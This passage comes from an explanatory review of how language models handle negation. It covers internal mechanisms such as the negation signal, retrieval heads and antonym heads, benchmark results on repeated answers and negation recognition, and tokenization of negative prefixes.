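*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also reports that when a prompt forbids a model to mention a concept, about 30% of heads suppress the concept while 27% help bring it back.

### How tuned models find another answer

Yoon and colleagues studied chat models instead of base models. They examined two sizes of Gemma 3, as well as Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemma 3 12B as the main case. To see how models handle negation successfully, they first looked only at questions where the model had given a suitable new answer, such as "Paris" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

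As in the base models, "not" affects the answer indirectly. In layers 8 to 11 of Gemma 3 12B, its effect reaches the words that indicate the kind of answer, here "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, the effect passes from those and other words in the prompt to the final position. The researchers measured each route by swapping its contents between the plain and negated prompts and seeing how far the model's preference moved from one answer towards the other. The preference moved 22% of the way when they swapped the route from "the capital of" to the final position, but only about 1% when they swapped the direct route from "not".

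Negation changes the vector at the final position in much the same way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the vector for each plain question from the vector for its negated version. The differences pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.85 to their mean, where 1 is identical. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. Removing it from the negated prompts brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. A signal this similar across questions about capitals, sports and colours can't specify an answer such as "Paris", so later layers must produce the replacement.

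The effect was much weaker in two of the other models. At the layer used for detailed tests, removing the signal raised the share of original answers from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 and made no difference in Llama. But Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) showed in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that both models have a shared representation of negation. They computed an average difference between 150 negated English sentences and their affirmative versions, then added or subtracted it while six chat models translated. Depending on the model and source language, adding it put a negation into 48% to 100% of translations of affirmative sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 99% of translations of negated ones. Random directions almost never had either effect.

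The results for Qwen3.5 and Llama may differ because the two studies intervened in different places. Nguyen and colleagues changed the vector of every word in the source sentence, while Yoon and colleagues changed only the vector at the final position. The tasks also differ. A translator only has to preserve a "not", without working out which answers it allows.

In Gemma 3 12B, three changes follow the negation signal:

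- Heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to the word it depends on, here "Spain", so "Madrid" gets less support.
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
- Certain neurons, the individual units of an MLP, favour a particular city, such as "Paris".

To test whether these parts affect the answer, the researchers reset some of them to the values they had on the plain question. Restoring five heads moved the model's preference 21% of the way back to the original answer, restoring 256 neurons moved it 25%, and restoring both sets moved it 35%. Restoring randomly chosen heads and neurons had almost no effect. These components therefore do affect the answer, but much of the change in preference seems to depend on others.

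Restoring the neurons made the original answer about 57 times as probable, on a geometric average, and the replacement about one-twelfth as probable. So under negation the same neurons both suppress "Madrid" and promote "Paris", and suppression looks at least as important here as promotion.

When a question is negated, the model still represents the kind of answer required. Yoon and colleagues identified one part of the final vector that controls the category of the answer and another that controls which member of the category the model prefers. Negation left the first part largely unchanged and shifted the second. Within a category, the shift went in a similar direction whatever the original answer was, and favoured the answer the model gave most often to negated questions.

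The model therefore has something like a stock alternative for each category. If the stock alternative for capitals is Paris, it is a correct answer when the model is asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but not when it is asked for one that is not the capital of France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models were less likely to change their answer when the original answer was also the stock alternative. Classical theories of human comprehension hold that people first represent the claim being denied and then use it to work out what to exclude. The models instead seem to suppress the original answer and promote the stock alternative, without a reliable check that the two are different.

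### When the correction is too weak

Yoon and colleagues then compared successes with failures, in which the model repeated its original answer. The same changes occurred in both, but they were smaller in the failures. When the question was negated, one head in Gemma 3 12B gave less of its attention to the words that the answer depends on. That share fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successes, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures.

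Harder questions are unlikely to explain the failures, because the head's attention also differed between versions of the same question. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some forms of negation, such as "not", and failed with others, such as "never". On average, the head gave 8.5% of its attention to the answer words in the successful versions of these questions and 16.2% in the failed ones.

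Strengthening the correction fixed many of the errors. The researchers took 606 cases in which Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer and strengthened the changes that negation normally causes:

| Intervention | Cases still repeating the original answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove what five retrieval heads take from the answer words | 94.9% |
| Double the change in 256 neurons | 58.6% |
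| Both | 57.6% |

In the other three models, the combined intervention left between 54% and 67% of cases unchanged. Strengthening randomly chosen components had very little effect in any of the four models.

The difference in attention is therefore a good sign of failure but probably not its main cause, because completely removing what the five heads retrieved corrected only about one case in twenty. Changing the neurons was far more effective. Doubling the neurons' changes in successful cases worked mainly by making the original answer less probable. The replacement's probability also fell, but by much less.

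Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This fits the idea that the correction is too weak, since a strongly supported answer needs a larger correction to overturn it. But the extra support doesn't seem to come from the retrieval heads. Those heads didn't give the original answer more support in failures than in successes in any of the four models, and in the smaller Gemma model they gave it less. The source of the extra support is still unknown.

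### A competing shortcut or a weak correction?

The two accounts differ on what causes the same kind of error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model processes negation correctly, but late attention overrides the result. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the process that should reject the original answer is too weak and may even favour that answer.

These explanations are compatible, as a simple sum shows. Suppose that the model chooses the wrong answer whenever its lead is above zero, where

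lead of the wrong answer = support from stored knowledge + support from shortcuts − correction for negation.

With hypothetical values of 3, 1 and 3.5, the lead is 0.5 and the model is wrong. Removing the shortcut brings the lead to −0.5, and so does raising the correction from 3.5 to 4.5. Either repair fixes the error, so a successful repair doesn't show whether the original fault was the shortcut or a weak correction. Both papers rely heavily on repairs of this kind.

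Their evidence also comes from different settings.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six base models, two of them in detail | Four chat models, one of them in most detail |
| Prompts | 648 pairs built from four templates | Questions about facts, logic and images from six benchmarks |
| What counts as failure | One wrong word is more probable than one right word | The model repeats its answer to the plain question |
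| Repair | Disable late attention | Strengthen the changes caused by negation |

The accounts may describe some of the same heads. The Gemma head whose attention fell too little is about two-thirds of the way through the model, within the range where shortcuts appeared in the base models. When it keeps attending to "Spain" in a negated question, it supports "Madrid" despite the "not", as a shortcut head does. Removing five such heads had little effect, but this doesn't contradict the overlap, because Zhou and colleagues disabled every head in up to half the layers.

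However, removing shortcuts would not obviously fix a model's reliance on a stock alternative. If its usual replacement is "Paris", a negated question about France needs a different answer, and the model may not have one ready. Zhou and colleagues' templates could easily miss this problem because their main test compares only one right word with one wrong word.

A third study suggests that negation is easier when it doesn't have to compete with a remembered fact. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether the claim "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or impossible to determine. Everything the model needs is in the prompt. The study proposes that the model works out two things:

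- whether the statement and the claim describe the same event (*m* = 1 if they do and 0 if not);
- whether their polarities agree (*ρ* = 1 if they do and −1 if not).

The product *mρ* is 1 if the claim is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if its truth is impossible to determine. If both sentences are negated, their polarities agree and the claim is true.

Qwen3 8B was right 99% of the time when it had to pick the relevant statement out of three. Adding or removing a "not" in that statement changed the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same edit to an irrelevant statement. The researchers found a part of the internal vector that tracked whether the polarities agreed. When they replaced that part with the same part from a prompt with the opposite relation, the answer reversed in more than 99% of cases where both prompts had a matching event.

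This performance holds for a narrow task. Doan and colleagues chose models that had passed their initial tests, and four of the seven they tried scored below 60% when the events didn't match. Qwen3 8B itself fell to 80% on a selection of more natural sentences. Their scheme also fails for "No one visited PlaceA", which it treats as a different event from "John visited PlaceA", although the first sentence makes the second false. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models of this size cannot process "not" at all. Both main accounts fit the result, since in each, negation has to overcome a remembered association.

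Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, but in different versions and with different prompts, so they can't show whether tuning weakened the shortcuts, strengthened the correction or did neither. A direct test would apply both repairs to the same prompts in the base and chat versions of one model. The two studies also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Affixes, long texts and reasoning models

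Both main accounts concern negation by separate words or contractions. When a word such as "unhappy" is a single token, attention heads have no separate "not" to carry to other tokens. The model might instead retrieve the negative meaning along with the rest of the word, as it would for "sad".

Two findings hint that some of the machinery applies beyond the word "not". The polarity signal that Doan and colleagues found using "did not" worked almost as well for the implicit negation "failed to". Nguyen and colleagues found 44 cases in which a model translated a negated Chinese sentence with an antonym or a prefix, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them, for example from "unwilling" to "want". But because the Chinese sentences contained an explicit "not", this shows only that the signal can affect the negative words a model writes, not that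 the model uses the signal to read such words.

Training results suggest that affixes differ from "not" in some way. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) further trained models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. BERT's accuracy on a set of reading questions about negation rose from 46.8% to 50.1% after training with affixes, but only to 48.3% after training with single words such as "not". Tan and Blanco didn't examine the model's internals, so the reason is unclear.

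Long documents pose a different problem, because the words a negation applies to may be far from the facts needed to answer. Neither main study measured how the effect of "not" changes with text length. In *SciTrek* (2025), a test of numerical questions about collections of scientific articles, none of 13 models got more than 19% of the 132 negated questions exactly right. The written reasoning of three models usually contained a correct plan, and the most common error was miscounting an article's references, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the models misread the negation.

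Reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering, are also largely unexplored. Both main accounts explain how a model forms its answer at the end of the prompt. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words first, and each new word requires another pass through all the layers. If it writes "Madrid is the capital, so I need another city", later passes can use that sentence as well as the original "not". But the sentence also repeats "Madrid", which could strengthen a shortcut head's effect. Neither study tested which effect is stronger.

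## How often current tuned models miss a negation

How often a tuned model misses a negation depends heavily on the task. On one test, recent models repeated their answers in 37% to 71% of cases. On another, the best commercial models of 2025 recognised the correct negation more than 90% of the time. Neither result is a good estimate of how often models miss negations in ordinary use, because few people make either kind of request.

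### Repeated answers in eight models

The repeated answers come from Yoon and colleagues, who tested six open-weight chat models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They built 105,048 question pairs from six existing datasets:

- PopQA and RippleEdits test remembered facts, with prompts such as "What is not the capital of India?" and "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".
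- PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds supply documents full of invented names and require the model to combine facts from them, as in "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"
- GQA and PTR ask about pictures, as in "What is not the color of the clean shirt?"

Each question has up to four negated versions, which use "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The table gives answer change rates for the half of the pairs that the researchers set aside for testing. Subtracting a rate from 100% gives the share of correct answers that the model repeated.

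| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average, four text sources | Average, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 13.5% | 26.8% | 32.2% | – | – | 28.9% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8% | 14.1% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2% | 32.0% | 65.3% | 30.5% | – | – | 46.0% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 31.1% | 50.4% | 42.3% | 58.3% | 44.4% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
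| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 43.6% | 39.1% | 31.6% | 61.4% | 57.1% | 42.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4% | 52.5% | 63.3% | 24.5% | 55.2% | 66.2% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 34.9% | 73.7% | 68.6% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 44.8% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% |

Llama and OLMo can't process images, so only the text averages allow a fair comparison of all eight models. On text, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than three open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The two best models, Gemma 3 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, still repeated more than 40% of their correct answers.

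Within the Gemma family, the overall rate rose with model size, from 39% to 47% to 63%. This is the opposite of the inverse scaling seen in 2022, but the comparison covers only one family, and the middle-sized model did worst on PhantomWiki.

When the models did change their answers, the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals, 87% to 98% of the time on average. A typical failure on this test therefore repeats the original answer rather than giving a confused or irrelevant one.

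Having the facts in the prompt did not reliably help. All eight models did worse on SynthWorlds than on PopQA, and three also did worse on PhantomWiki. In the "John visited PlaceA" experiments, by contrast, Qwen3 8B handled negation almost perfectly when the prompt contained everything it needed. The SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki documents are harder to use because the model may have to work through several relationships before reaching the one the question negates.

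Small differences in the ranking mean little. Each model was scored only on the plain questions it answered correctly, which ranged from 32% to 54% of the total, so the models were scored on different sets of questions. The average also gives each source equal weight, though SynthWorlds supplies less than 1% of the pairs. Either of these could easily explain Gemma 3 27B's lead over Claude Sonnet 5.

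### Why confident answers change less often

Across the six open models, Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the less often that answer changed when the question was negated, though the strength and shape of this trend varied by model. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. The trend is the opposite of what we would expect from a person, since someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't.

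This pattern would arise if models correct for negation too weakly, as the internal evidence suggested. Suppose that adding "not" always divides the odds of the model's original answer over the best alternative by 20. Odds of 10 to 1 fall to 1 to 2, so the model switches answers. Odds of 200 to 1 fall only to 10 to 1, so the model repeats its original answer.

The trend could also have other causes. The researchers ranked confidence within each model, not within each source. If a model is most confident on a source whose negated questions are hard for some other reason, confidence and missed negations will appear linked. Confident answers also tend to come from familiar questions, and a "not" in a very familiar question looks especially like a typo.

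### Are the questions fair?

Models may be treating the "not" as a mistake, which is a serious problem for interpreting the results. Almost any place name is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", and it is hard to see why anyone would want one. A person who received this question by text message might reasonably assume a slip and reply "Madrid", or ask what the sender meant. The answer change rate counts "Madrid" as a failure whether the model failed to apply the "not" or treated it as a mistake.

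The internal evidence doesn't settle this either, because a model that had learned to discount improbable words would also show a weak correction. Comparing the model with people would help, but Yoon and colleagues did not have people answer the questions.

Their checks on the questions are less worrying. GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the pairs for grammar, clarity and scope, and three of the researchers then judged a sample of 240. Agreement was high on grammar and clarity. All three people agreed on scope for only 77% of the questions, and their majority view matched the model's for 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.33 between the people and the model. The researchers point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly every item passes, as happened here.

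Bad questions are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Even if a tenth of the remaining questions were faulty and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer on all of them, it would still have repeated its answer on about 33% of the sound questions, compared with the 40% reported.

The scoring looks sound too. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether each new answer repeated the old one, and it agreed with the human majority in 100 of 102 cases. Those answers all came from Gemma 3 12B, so the check didn't cover Luna's judgments of its own answers. But there is little room for favouritism in deciding whether two short answers match.

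A bigger gap is that the paper reproduces the instructions for the judge but not those for the tested models. It reports that the open models always chose the most probable next token, but not whether any model could reason in writing before it answered. An instruction such as "Answer in one word" would leave a model no room to challenge the question, while "Read the question carefully" might make a slip less likely. Without these details, it is hard to tell how the same models would respond in an ordinary chat.

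The results also do not show that these models misread four in ten ordinary requests. The "not" in "Which of these recipes does not contain nuts?" is harder to dismiss because the question has a clear purpose and a short list of possible answers.

### Recognising the correct negation

Thunder-NUBench, the test that So and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models, removes any doubt about whether the negation is intentional, because it asks for one. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the four options would look like this:

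- Correct negation: "He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting."
- Local negation, which denies only part of the sentence: "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting."
- Contradiction: "He submitted the report and missed the meeting."
- Paraphrase: "He handed in the report and went to the meeting."

The real sentences are longer and come mostly from Wikipedia. The models had to reply with a single letter and saw no examples. The first column below shows results with a short definition of negation, and the second shows results with a detailed procedure for negating a sentence. The error counts are for the detailed procedure, out of 1,261 questions.

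| Model | Accuracy, definition | Accuracy, procedure | Chose local negation | Chose contradiction | Chose paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8% | 51.4% | 438 | 91 | 84 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 68.6% | 72.9% | 275 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 75.6% | 253 | 53 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 86.3% | 129 | 44 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% | 86.5% | 152 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7% | 90.2% | 112 | 12 | 0 |
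| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 91.5% | 97 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 93.6% | 61 | 20 | 0 |

The six commercial models together chose the paraphrase, which a model that ignores negation might pick, only three times in more than 7,500 answers. Most of their errors were local negations, which have a "not" in the wrong place. These models evidently detect that a negation is needed, and their remaining errors mainly involve its scope.

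*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar difference when models learned from examples in the prompt to mark the negation and its scope in a sentence. The models managed both tasks to some extent but not perfectly, and their success depended on the answer format. The researchers also looked for function vectors, internal vectors that capture a task learned from examples. They extracted one for finding the negative word but had more trouble extracting one for finding its scope.

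The difficult sentence types differ between models. With the detailed procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the local negation most often when it fell in a participle clause, such as "not walking through the park" (12% of questions), compared with only 3% for adverbial clauses, such as "because it was not raining". GPT-4o mini had the most trouble with sentences that join two claims, choosing the local negation 38% of the time.

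Some of these answers are errors only under the test's strict logic. The correct negation of "If it rains, the match is cancelled" is "It rains and the match is not cancelled", but in conversation someone might well deny it by saying "If it rains, the match isn't cancelled." A model that picks an option closer to the conversational denial has not misunderstood "not" in a way that would matter to most users.

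Even a simple answer format can distort the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average accuracy fell from 91.5% to 82.5% when So and colleagues added ten examples to a prompt that already contained the detailed procedure. In the run whose errors they broke down, they marked 150 replies wrong for not being a single letter. Among the valid replies, only 87 were wrong, an accuracy of about 92%. The examples disrupted the format of the model's answers, but there was little sign that they affected its grasp of negation.

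Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both tests, chose the paraphrase in only 7% of the Thunder-NUBench questions but repeated its original answer to 71% of the negated questions. Recognising a negation when that is the whole task seems much easier than applying one while answering a question about something else, so a good score on the first is weak evidence of reliability on the second.

### True-or-false judgements in four languages

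Judging whether a statement follows from a text is closer to ordinary work than either of those tasks. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues tested this in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025), also circulated as *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?*. They gave nine instruction-tuned models from 2024 short texts, each with two versions of a claim, such as "There is someone jumping" and "There isn't anyone jumping". Each model judged the two versions separately as true or false.

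The researchers removed every item that the text left undecided, so exactly one version of each claim was true, and a model that gave both versions the same answer was wrong about one of them. Larger models usually gave opposite answers to a larger share of the pairs. For Llama 3, this share ranged from 49% to 81% across languages and datasets at 3 billion parameters, and from 79% to 95% at 70 billion. For Qwen 2.5, it ranged from 38% to 65% at 1.5 billion parameters, and from 70% to 93% at 72 billion. However, a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters did worse than one with 12 billion on several of the datasets.

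These rates are not directly comparable with answer change rates, because a model that guessed would give opposite answers half the time, and opposite answers can both be wrong. Still, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave opposite answers to 76% to 89% of the pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B changed only 29% of its answers in the test by Yoon and colleagues. Negation is probably easier to apply when the model only has to choose between "true" and "false" than when it has to find a new answer.

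The link between model size and handling of negation was strong for factual passages of about 50 words but weaker for image captions of about 11 words. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest this is because the passages contain the facts needed to judge a claim, while the captions depend more on unstated assumptions.

The effect of language is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the models' accuracy and robustness depend on language, with better accuracy in English than in German or Czech. But the results section reports that the differences were not statistically significant. The Czech, German and Ukrainian versions were also machine translations, and the researchers checked only samples of them. In one case, the system translated "A man isn't eating pb and j" into Ukrainian as a sentence about ice cream with soy beans, an error that disappeared when they removed the negation. Translation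 errors may therefore explain some of the apparent failures in those languages.

In 2023, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues built a true-or-false test of negation with about 400,000 sentences, *This is not a Dataset*, and found that large models of the time handled negation poorly. The newer results suggest considerable progress on this kind of task, though the best Llama model still failed on at least one pair in twenty.

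### Negated idioms

Figurative language adds a difficulty that none of these tests cover. The blog post *As Easy as Rocket Science* gives the example "not a walk in the park". A model must recognise that "a walk in the park" means an easy task before it can apply the "not" correctly. The full phrase implies that the task is hard, not just that it isn't easy. The post's title reverses its apparent meaning without any negative word, because rocket science is the standard example of something difficult.

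Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026), in *As Easy as Rocket Science*, added negation labels to an existing dataset of figurative language and tested a range of models on it. They found that negation combined with figurative language can be particularly challenging. Performance also depended strongly on prompt style, both overall and for different types of negation. A single score for a model would therefore be misleading, since rewording the task could change it substantially.

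### Step-by-step reasoning and stronger models

Step-by-step reasoning could change all of these rates, but the main tests above do not measure its effect by giving one model the same negated questions with reasoning on and off. Vrabcová and colleagues required an immediate "True" or "False", So and colleagues required a single letter, and Yoon and colleagues do not report whether reasoning was on.

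Thunder-NUBench tests models with two sets of instructions, which offers some indirect evidence. The detailed set tells the model to identify the main clause, ignore subordinate clauses and then negate the main verb, but doesn't let it write down these steps. These instructions improved every commercial model, by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and as much as 14.5 for GPT-4.1 mini. Across 27 open models, counting base and tuned versions separately, average accuracy rose only from 51.9% to 52.0% when the models answered by choosing a letter. A procedure seems to help only if a model is capable enough to follow it.

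However, part of the commercial models' improvement probably came from learning the test's rules. The procedure states that the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B". On sentences that join two claims, GPT-4.1 mini chose the local negation 51% of the time with the short definition but only 17% with the procedure. It may already have been able to work out the scope, but not which kind of denial the question required.

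On the odd questions about capitals, a reasoning model might treat the "not" as a typo and answer "Madrid". That answer would count as a failure, even though the written steps could show that the model had detected the "not".

Yoon and colleagues also did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 was its developer's most capable model when they published their results in October. The Gemma models improved with size, so stronger models may well repeat fewer answers. But greater knowledge does not by itself make a model better at handling "not". GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52% of the plain questions correctly, more than any of the open models, and still repeated more of its answers than Qwen3.5 9B did.

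## Antonyms, negative prefixes and negative questions

Most tests of negation reverse a statement with a separate word such as "not", whereas antonyms and negative prefixes put the reversal inside a word. Tuned models recognise most negative prefixes, even though this ought to make the reversal harder to detect. They seem to do much worse on questions such as "Is it not correct that...?", although the right answer to these is often unclear.

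### Why opposites look alike to a model

Antonyms tend to get similar vectors because, like "good" and "not good", they appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" can both follow "The water is", as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out, and "happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) calls this the distributional paradox of antonyms. One older remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors after training to push antonyms apart and pull synonyms together, but it needs ready-made lists of both.

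The same thing happens with whole sentences. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that replacing a word with its antonym or adding a negation changed the models' sentence vectors less than the researchers had expected, perhaps because the two sentences shared nearly all their other words. A search tool that ranks passages by vector similarity could therefore easily place a passage that contradicts a claim next to one that supports it. Antonyms did change the vectors more than synonyms did, so the vectors reflected some of the difference in meaning.

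Writers often use opposites together, as in "hot and cold", which also helps distinguish antonyms from synonyms in text. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, compared how often word pairs shared a sentence with how often they would by chance, using 17.7 million sentences of American English. Two words that each appear in 10,000 of those sentences would share about six by chance. Among adjectives, 97% of antonym pairs had a statistically significant tendency to share sentences, compared with 76% of synonym pairs. Antonyms were also closer together, averaging 14 words apart, compared with 17 for synonyms.

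This may be why earlier studies cited by Cao and colleagues found that language models of all sizes predict a word's antonym much better than its other relations. Cao and colleagues warn that the models could be using a shortcut. A model that completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold" may have learned only that the two words often appear together.

Early models had trouble telling antonyms from synonyms. In 2023, Truong and colleagues gave models 2,000 pairs of words, such as "superiority" and "inferiority", and asked whether the words in each pair were antonyms or synonyms. Half were antonyms, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-J scored 49.0% and GPT-3 scored 50.1%. InstructGPT reached 68.7%, and 78.0% when the prompt defined the two terms. FLAN-T5 scored only 50.7% even with the definitions, so instruction tuning alone was evidently not enough. The distinction could be learned, since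 a version of BERT trained on such pairs had already reached 92.5%.

InstructGPT's advantage did not extend to producing antonyms. Given prompts such as "Greed is an antonym of", both GPT-3 and InstructGPT gave about half of the total probability of their most likely next words to wrong answers such as "avarice" and "desire". Truong and colleagues cite a study from the same year that found ChatGPT understood antonyms much better than earlier models.

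### Attention heads that produce opposites

Some attention heads appear to specialise in opposites. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, found them without running the models at all. They calculated from each head's parameters which words it would make more probable when it attends to a given word. For each head, this gives a table *M* in which the entry for "hot" and "cold" measures how strongly the head promotes "cold" when it attends to "hot". They then scored every head on about 90 antonym pairs:

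antonym score = share of pairs in which the second word is among the head's top-scoring outputs for the first.

"Top-scoring" meant the top 25 words for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies, and the top 10 for the others. A head counted as an antonym head if it scored at least 15%. Almost no randomly generated heads reached 15% on any of the study's 20 relations.

| Model | Antonym heads | Synonym heads | Best head's antonym score |
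|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 3 | 64% |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 7 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 2 | 62% |

Every model had more antonym heads than synonym heads. A word usually has one standard antonym but may have several synonyms, which makes any particular synonym harder to predict, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that models handle antonyms better. Most of the models also had a few heads that make the antonym less probable rather than more.

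To check the scores, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by the first word of a pair. The heads' outputs had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with the predictions across these five models. For other relations, they also disabled the relevant heads. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on naming capitals from 97% to zero. They did not run this test for antonyms, so it remains unclear how much models depend on the antonym heads. It is also unclear whether those heads help with negation, for instance by supplying "solid" when a prompt contains "not a gas".

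*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models learn opposites mostly pair by pair. The researchers trained a simple classifier to name the relation between two nouns from their vectors, then tested it on words not in its training data. They subtracted the score of a classifier trained on random vectors, so zero means the vectors did not help. With vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.25 for recognising a more general term, as "bird" is for "robin", but only 0.15 for antonyms. FastText, a much simpler system that gives each word a single fixed vector, did about as well on antonyms, at 0.16.

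An attention head can store the fact that "hot" goes with "cold", but that doesn't help the model recognise an unfamiliar pair. The probing result is tentative because the test had only 137 pairs of opposite noun senses, such as "day" and "night", whereas many of the most familiar antonyms are adjectives. Neither study compares a tuned model with its base version, so neither shows whether preference tuning changes how a model represents opposites.

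### How tokenizers hide negative prefixes

A reader who has never seen the word "nontumoral" can work out its meaning from "non-" and "tumoral", but a language model may not receive the word divided that way. Many tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, build their vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together, whether or not the result is a unit of meaning. A tokenizer might therefore split "nontumoral" into "nont", "um" and "oral", leaving the prefix as only part of a longer token.

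Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, measured how often this happens in 2,089 English words with negative prefixes or suffixes. The best tokenizer they tested, from Google's T5 models, kept the affix as a separate token in about 75% of the words. GPT-4's tokenizer did so in 67%. It split "anticlinal", a term from geology, into "antic", "l" and "inal". In words such as "illogical", a common error was to split off "ill" instead of "il-".

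They then asked three tuned models whether each word contained negation, and did the same for 2,055 words without it. The longer prompt explained what negation meant and gave "decentralize" as an example of a word that contains it and "deserve" as an example of one that only happens to begin with "de". In the last column, a hyphen separates the affix from the rest of the word, as in "un-intended".

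| Model | Affix kept as a token | Negated words, short prompt | Negated words, long prompt | Other words, long prompt | Negated words with hyphen, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 78.3% | 89.0% | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 70.7% | 76.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 75% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 94.8% |

The models recognised most of the negated words, including many whose affix the tokenizer had not preserved. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splitting and accuracy. BERT's tokenizer preserved only 52% of the affixes, yet after training on part of the list, BERT reached 94.9% accuracy on the rest, the best of five smaller models. A model can learn the meaning of a familiar word from its contexts, however the tokenizer divides it.

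Splitting seems to matter for some models. Adding a hyphen raised Llama 2's accuracy by 19 points, FLAN-T5's by 9 and GPT-4's by less than 3. But the hyphen also draws attention to the prefix, so better tokens may not account for the whole improvement.

Tests with invented words show how much the models rely on familiar words. The researchers attached 40 negative and 40 other affixes to made-up words, producing items such as "dis-roagly" and "auto-roagly". GPT-4 identified only 43% of the negative items as negative, Llama 2 58% and FLAN-T5 63%, although all three correctly classified at least 96% of the others as not negative. Most errors involved affixes that are negative in some words but not in others, such as "re-" and "para-". These errors are hard to call failures, since a person couldn't be sure what "re-roagly" means either.

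Many of GPT-4's mistakes on real words are just as debatable. Of its 235 errors with the long prompt, about 42% involved reversed actions or directions, as in "detach" and "downstairs", and another 13% involved words for insufficiency, such as "underpay". A person can understand "downstairs" and still say that it contains no negation. A further 11% came from mistakes in the word list, which counted "uncle" as negated. Only about 17% of the errors, or some 40 words, involved ordinary negated words such as "immortal".

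FLAN-T5 also correctly identified 96% of 330 words as having no negative affix, though each begins or ends with a token that resembles one. Most of its errors were on words such as "unidirectional", where the tokenizer had split "uni-" to produce "un-".

Models tend to treat a negative prefix as a sign of something bad, although words with negative affixes, such as "fearless" and "incredible", can express praise. When Truong and colleagues asked for the sentiment of individual words, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 often labelled neutral words as negative, and GPT-4 often labelled positive ones as neutral. The effect was small in film reviews, where the models judged sentences containing negative affixes about as accurately as other sentences. They did slightly worse when the researchers changed words such as "uninteresting" to "not interesting".

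### Yes/no bias and the competence floor

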